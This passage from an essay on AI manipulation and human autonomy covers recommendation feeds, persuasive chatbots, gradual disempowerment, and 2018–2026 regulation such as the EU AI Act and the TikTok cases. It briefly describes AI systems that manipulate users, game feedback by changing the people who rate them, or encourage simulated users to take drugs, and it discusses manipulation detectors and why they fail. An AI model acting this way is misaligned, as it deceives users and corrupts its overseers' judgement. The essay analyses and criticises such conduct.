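The feed is the hardest case for the older definitions of manipulation. The engineers wanted clicks and weren't trying to make anyone angry, so nobody tried to lead Maria astray, as Noggle's account of manipulation requires. Yet the feed may have changed her more than either of the other systems would. It seems better to say that a system can damage autonomy without manipulating anyone than to stretch the word "manipulation" to cover such cases. Using the word often also encourages people to look for someone who intended the harm, and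 with a feed there may be no such person.

The chatbot is the hardest case to judge. Jones and Bergen use the selective presentation of facts to illustrate why there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A good barrister selects facts too, but the jury knows that she represents one side and hears from the other side next. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that true statements can also mislead by what they imply, as when someone who wants you to miss a flight mentions recent plane crashes.

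Christman's test asks whether Maria would keep her new opinion if she learned how the chatbot had chosen its facts. The experiments on conspiracy theories give some reason for optimism, since people changed their minds about as much when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them. But those people knew about the AI's aim, which the facts mostly supported. Learning that a chatbot left out half the evidence is a much better reason to reconsider than learning its aim.

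### Parents, schools and advertisers

Families and institutions have always shaped what people want, so nobody can object to algorithms on the ground that people used to be free of influence. Parents choose a child's language and religion before the child can object. Schools teach children how to behave, and advertisers try to make people want to buy things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose control of society, accepts that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Even the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies.

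The objection is right that shaping people cannot be wrong in itself, but that doesn't make every kind of shaping equally acceptable. Most people already distinguish a good school from a cult. Critics of optimisation have to explain why it is more like a cult than a good school.

Adaptation to the individual is worrying mainly because it removes a defence. If everyone in town sees the same misleading poster, someone who knows better can point out the mistake to the rest, but if everyone sees a different message, each person has to find the mistake alone. Adaptation itself is common. Parents adapt far more closely than any feed, and learn early on which threats work on which child, and a good tutor adapts too.

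Secrecy might also distinguish this shaping from upbringing, though much of upbringing happens unnoticed too, as when children pick up an accent. Parents can usually explain their choices later, and the grown child can decide whether they were good. The engineers who run a feed may be unable to say why it showed Maria a particular post. More openness would help only partly, since warnings about slanted writing assistants and targeted political ads did not remove their effects.

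Scale makes a difference that is easy to calculate. Suppose 10,000 couples each push their child's opinion of a tax by about ten points, in directions that have nothing to do with each other. The pushes largely cancel, and the average opinion typically moves by only

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.1 \text{ points}$$

If a feed pushes the same 10,000 people two points in one direction, their average moves by two points. The feed changes each person much less than their parents did, but it moves the average twenty times as much. The second figure applies when parents push in different directions. In real societies they often push the same way, as churches and national curriculums have done for centuries. A large platform's scale therefore puts it in the same class as those institutions, and societies have long argued about how to control them.

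It is more serious if a single party controls the target. A child's parents, teachers and friends all want different things, and the child learns partly by noticing that they disagree. Most people now condemn attempts by a single party to control all these influences, as totalitarian states tried to do with youth organisations. The long history of people shaping one another is a poor defence of the practice, because it includes such attempts. But no current platform comes close to that control, and Maria is also influenced by her colleagues, her family and television.

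The last difference, that people cannot answer back, is probably the most important. A teenager can tell her parents that their rules are unfair, and they may change the rules out of shame or because she persuades them. If Maria writes an angry comment about her feed, the algorithm may count it as engagement. Babies can't answer back either, but good parents are raising someone who eventually will. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future. Parents who respect that right want their child to be able to reject the other things they want for her. A loop that maximises clicks doesn't include that goal unless someone adds it.

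None of these features is new, and each also occurs in shaping that people accept. An optimised system becomes more objectionable the more of these features it combines. Advertising has several, but people can usually recognise an advert and hear from the advertiser's competitors.

The person's age also matters. An adult has existing values that a system might replace, as happened to Beth. A child who grows up with recommendation systems may have no earlier tastes to compare with the new ones. The feed is part of that child's upbringing, and Christman's test becomes very hard to apply.

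### Voters shaped by those they judge

Christman writes in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the liberal tradition treats political power as legitimate only if the people who live under it can freely support it. This assumes that citizens can examine their own values and political convictions. If a government can shape those convictions, its citizens' support is weaker evidence that its power is legitimate.

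Suppose only 45% of voters approve of a government, because hospital waiting times are long. The government could win over another 10% of voters by shortening the waits. If it could adjust what people see, it might also win them over by making them care less about hospitals. It would get 55% of the vote either way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes the same fault in machine training under the name "feedback tampering". A system influences the person who rates it, so its rating rises without the person being better off.

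Governments were shaping their future voters long before AI, mainly through schools. The philosopher Harry Brighouse argued in 1998 that this is a problem for liberal states, since a state can't gain much legitimacy from consent that its own lessons produced. He thought schools could avoid the problem by teaching pupils to think critically, including about the state. The same standard could apply to a feed or a chatbot, since influence does much less damage to consent when it leaves citizens able to turn against whoever influenced them.

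Shaped voters also keep some ability to resist, because they still notice the price of food and whether an ambulance comes, and no feed controls those. Rival parties will also try to shape them in opposite directions, but this competition protects elections better than it protects individuals. If equally effective systems on two sides each win over a million people, the election result may be the same as if neither system had existed, but two million people will hold opinions that someone else selected for them.

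### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any government or AI system planning it. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaced most of that work and thought, the systems would no longer depend on people, who would find them harder to steer as a result.

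The argument about culture is that ideas have until now needed people to pass them on, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. This set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting idea could be. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot developed a moody personality that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the text available for training, and later models from other companies could easily take on the same character.

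A separate concern is that AI systems could test new stories and slogans faster than people learn to resist them. Societies did learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, but slowly. This kind of optimisation would shape a whole culture without targeting any particular belief. Human culture might flourish at first while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little power within modern states.

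Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have had to give them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. A state that collected most of its taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing laws mean.

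Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence parts of society have on each other can spread damage as well as correct it, as when tobacco companies used their money to change both policy and public attitudes. Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If the state protects culture from harmful AI, it gains power over how citizens understand the world, and giving citizens more power over the state also gives more power to anyone who can shape the citizens.

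People who work on AI safety often object that well-behaved AI systems would help to prevent this. Citizens could ask a trustworthy assistant whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody would notice. It is less convincing about competition, because a company that knows automation is bad for society may still go bankrupt if it alone refuses to automate. Assistants might help companies and governments negotiate an agreement, but someone would still have to enforce it.

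Critics can also point out that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. No society has yet tried to keep its institutions going when almost everyone does little paid work.

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it first appears. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over many decades, found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers dispute this, but Norway shows that a democracy can become rich from oil and remain a democracy. The institutions a country has before it becomes rich may matter more than the source of its wealth.

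The cultural part of the argument has the least direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture's dependence on people is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a culture that doesn't depend on them. The lack of such an example also makes their claim hard to test. The small effects in the feed experiments do not refute the claim, because nearly everything in those feeds still came from a culture that people had made.

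## 2018 to 2026: laws and safeguards against manipulation

Lawmakers have banned certain methods of shaping people, made companies disclose facts about their products, or made them look for risks and reduce them, rather than trying to forbid shaping people as such. In 2018, California outlawed passing a bot off as a person to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, however persuasive it is.

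The EU's AI Act goes much further. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned some AI systems because of how they affect people's decisions.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Under the main rule, Article 5(1)(a), an authority must show that an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The authority must also show a plausible causal link between the technique and the decision, and between the decision and the harm.

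The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. Courts will ultimately decide what they mean, but for now the best guide is the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. According to the Commission, manipulation can break the rule even if nobody intended it. A system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, for example by exploiting reinforcement learning from human feedback, as did the model that encouraged simulated users to take drugs. A provider that took appropriate precautions has not broken the rule if the manipulation is incidental. Telling people about the influence does not excuse it if they still can't resist it.

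The distortion has to be substantial. An authority would normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but with a personalised system it can consider how particular individuals respond instead. This matters if a system harms only a small minority of its users.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission would allow a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Those smokers might never learn why they stopped, so according to several accounts of autonomy they would have lost some of it. But the EU bans such influence only when it also does significant harm.

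A second rule, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Under it, the authority does not have to show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing. This is Skinner's variable schedule, run by an algorithm. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this rule, so a lonely adult would have to rely on the first rule.

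The table applies the main rule to two systems. The last row is a prediction.

| What an authority must show | Feed tuned for time spent | Chatbot trained to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Disputable, since the Commission accepts transparent recommendations that leave users in control | Likely if the chatbot hides its aim or misleads people |
| Material distortion | People stay longer than they would if they understood the feed | People make a different decision, which takes more than a small shift in opinion |
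| Significant harm | Possible for users who lose a lot of sleep or become depressed | Depends on the subject |
| Likely result | Lawful for most adults, doubtful for children | Illegal if it costs people their savings, probably lawful if it changes their view of an airport |

Whether the chatbot would be banned depends almost entirely on whether it causes harm. A commercial chatbot that ruined its customers by secretly steering them into risky investments would be a strong case for a ban. A chatbot that gives Maria only the facts in favour of the airport might also count as deceptive, because accurate information can be misleading under EU consumer law. But a new opinion about an airport is not obviously a physical, psychological or financial harm.

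The ban therefore mostly doesn't cover Chollet's main fear, a company that adjusts people's political beliefs. Separate EU rules let political advertisers target people online only with data those people have supplied and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. These rules would prohibit much of what Cambridge Analytica did, but they apply to adverts, not to the order of ordinary posts in a feed.

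### Enforcement so far

Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the threshold for applying them as high and partly subjective. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a penalty for manipulation under Article 5.

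The EU's AI Office, which oversees the makers of general-purpose models, first used its investigative powers on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its requests concerned safety and security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright. Some of the replies may discuss manipulation, but the Commission has not announced an investigation into it.

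The ban on manipulation is harder to enforce than a newer ban in the same article. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider can break this rule if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards. An investigator can test that by prompting the system for an image. But to prove manipulation, the investigator has to show how a system affects people's decisions. The best evidence would be a randomised trial on real users, which usually only the company can run.

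Another part of the Act requires much less proof. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated systems. This should help against impersonation but probably does little against persuasion, since Cheng and colleagues found that advice labelled as AI-written influenced people just as much as advice labelled as human.

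### Addictive design

The EU has acted more visibly against addictive feeds, using the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The Commission can therefore win a case by showing that a platform's assessment or precautions were inadequate, without proving that the feed harmed a particular person.

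In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, which keeps rewarding users with new videos and could put them on "autopilot". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

In November, the Commission announced further preliminary findings about TikTok feeds that keep showing people more of what they have watched, even when the subject is weight loss or mental illness. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to the preferences users state. TikTok rejected these findings too. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual turnover.

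This demand comes unusually close to regulating an optimisation loop directly, because it would change what the loop measures. Nobody has shown that it would work. TikTok could replace viewing time with likes or return visits and still promote much the same videos. Using stated preferences has its own problem, since Milli and colleagues found that users' preferred feeds kept the hostility toward their opponents. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for clear, binding design rules instead of quick fixes. With such rules, the Commission would not have to argue about each platform separately, but the rules could also write a mistaken remedy into law.

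In the United States, most safeguards against manipulation have come from the states and the courts. A 2024 California law restricts feeds that use a child's data to select posts, unless a parent consents. The state has to prove only how the feed works, not that it harmed anyone. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025, though technology companies have continued to challenge it.

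People who sue over their own injuries have to prove much more. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers had to prove that the design was a substantial cause of her harm. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to change designs that might lead to thousands of similar claims, though one person's case is not evidence of the average effect on users.

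### Companion chatbots

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's law took effect in January 2026. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. In California, if the operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and people harmed by a violation of the law can sue.

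An early draft of the California bill would have stopped companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that ban, so the final law regulates what the chatbot discloses much more than how a company trains it. Washington State's law, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, does address some techniques used on children, such as a chatbot acting hurt when a child wants to leave.

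No trial appears to have tested whether a reminder every three hours protects anyone. People in the MIT trial typically used ChatGPT far too briefly to see one, though heavy users might still see them.

China has gone further in regulating the purpose of these products. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause dependence. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom human-like agents as the date approached. Banning certain goals suits optimised systems better than listing forbidden phrases, but a company that trains a chatbot only for return visits can still cause dependence without ever naming it as a goal. The Chinese state also decides what political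 answers chatbots may give, so it is not a neutral guardian of its citizens' autonomy.

### Rights over the mind

Some lawyers and neuroscientists want the law to protect the mind itself. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a consumer headset.

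UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, asking governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It covers brain data and also other data from which someone could infer a person's mental state. A right that covered only brain data would not protect Maria, because her feed is based on her clicks and never measures her brain.

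### What developers test for

Many AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such measures are voluntary.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model crosses it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had not reached the threshold.

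The company published a fuller account of its tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The 10,101 participants, in the US, the UK and India, talked with a model about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers measured whether their beliefs and behaviour changed. The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to and was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. Its success varied by subject and country, so a good result on health questions in the UK would not show that a model is safe on financial questions in India.

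How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. This is a problem for Article 5, which requires an authority to identify a technique before considering its effect. An investigator looking for flattery or threats might find nothing wrong with a model that persuades people mainly with factual claims.

DeepMind's threshold also concerns severe harm on a large scale, so a model could seriously harm a few users without reaching it. The company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed.

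The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published in 2025 had no threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had included persuasion, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Help Net Security reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation. Most large developers have signed a voluntary EU code for showing that they comply with the Act, though Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not.

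### Warnings during a conversation

Users could also be protected without relying on the company behind the chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. In the study, 488 Americans asked a model for advice while it secretly steered them toward something harmful, such as risky investments. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged suspicious replies, and these participants could click to see the tactic, the exact phrase and the aim it might serve.

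People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the model's target on a 100-point scale without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16 points).

DISARM had a much better result than pop-up warnings on political ads or telling people that a writing assistant was biased. The most likely reason is that it pointed to particular sentences and explained whose interests they served. But some participants may have reported less change because the interface made the sensible answer obvious. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after the chat. They tested only chats with harmful aims, so they did not test whether the same warnings would make people reject good advice.

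The larger problem is that DISARM had access to the manipulator's plans. Before each reply, the manipulating model recorded which tactic it was about to use, and the interface displayed it. When the researchers used another language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its answers matched those of human judges barely more than chance would predict. The judges agreed only moderately with each other.

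Even a good detector would struggle if manipulation is rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of honest ones. The share of warnings that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.8\%$$

Users would soon learn to ignore it. A law giving independent auditors access to a chatbot's hidden instructions might therefore protect people better than a detector that checks only the conversation.

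### Training people in advance

Another approach, which psychologists call inoculation, teaches people to recognise tactics before they meet them. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains that puts the effect of such methods at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. This would be roughly eight or nine points on the scale used in the DISARM trial. Most of that research dealt with single messages, whereas a chatbot can change tactics when one fails.

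Effects outside the laboratory seem smaller. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulative tactics as adverts on YouTube and tested about 22,600 people with a single question. Those who had seen a video within the past day were about 5% better at recognising the tactic. People who recognise a tactic may also still be swayed by it. A 2023 reanalysis of games that teach people to spot fake news found that they mostly made players more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones.

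### Controls that users set themselves

Chollet wanted users to set the target for their own feeds. Platforms already offer some controls, but these can be weak. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls with more than 22,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, a browser extension sent YouTube a randomly chosen signal or none. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of similar recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The European Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough either, because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

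The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to find and to stop resetting it when people reopened the app. The 2020 experiments give little reason to expect that a chronological feed would change people's political attitudes within a few months.

Feeds that follow a user's written instructions are closer to what Chollet proposed. In a 2025 study of a system called Bonsai, 15 users of the social network Bluesky described the feeds they wanted in their own words. They could find new material and remove posts they disliked, but it took more effort than they were used to. A study of 15 volunteers can show that such a feed is usable, but not how many people would keep adjusting one or whether their aims would stay their own after a year of using it.
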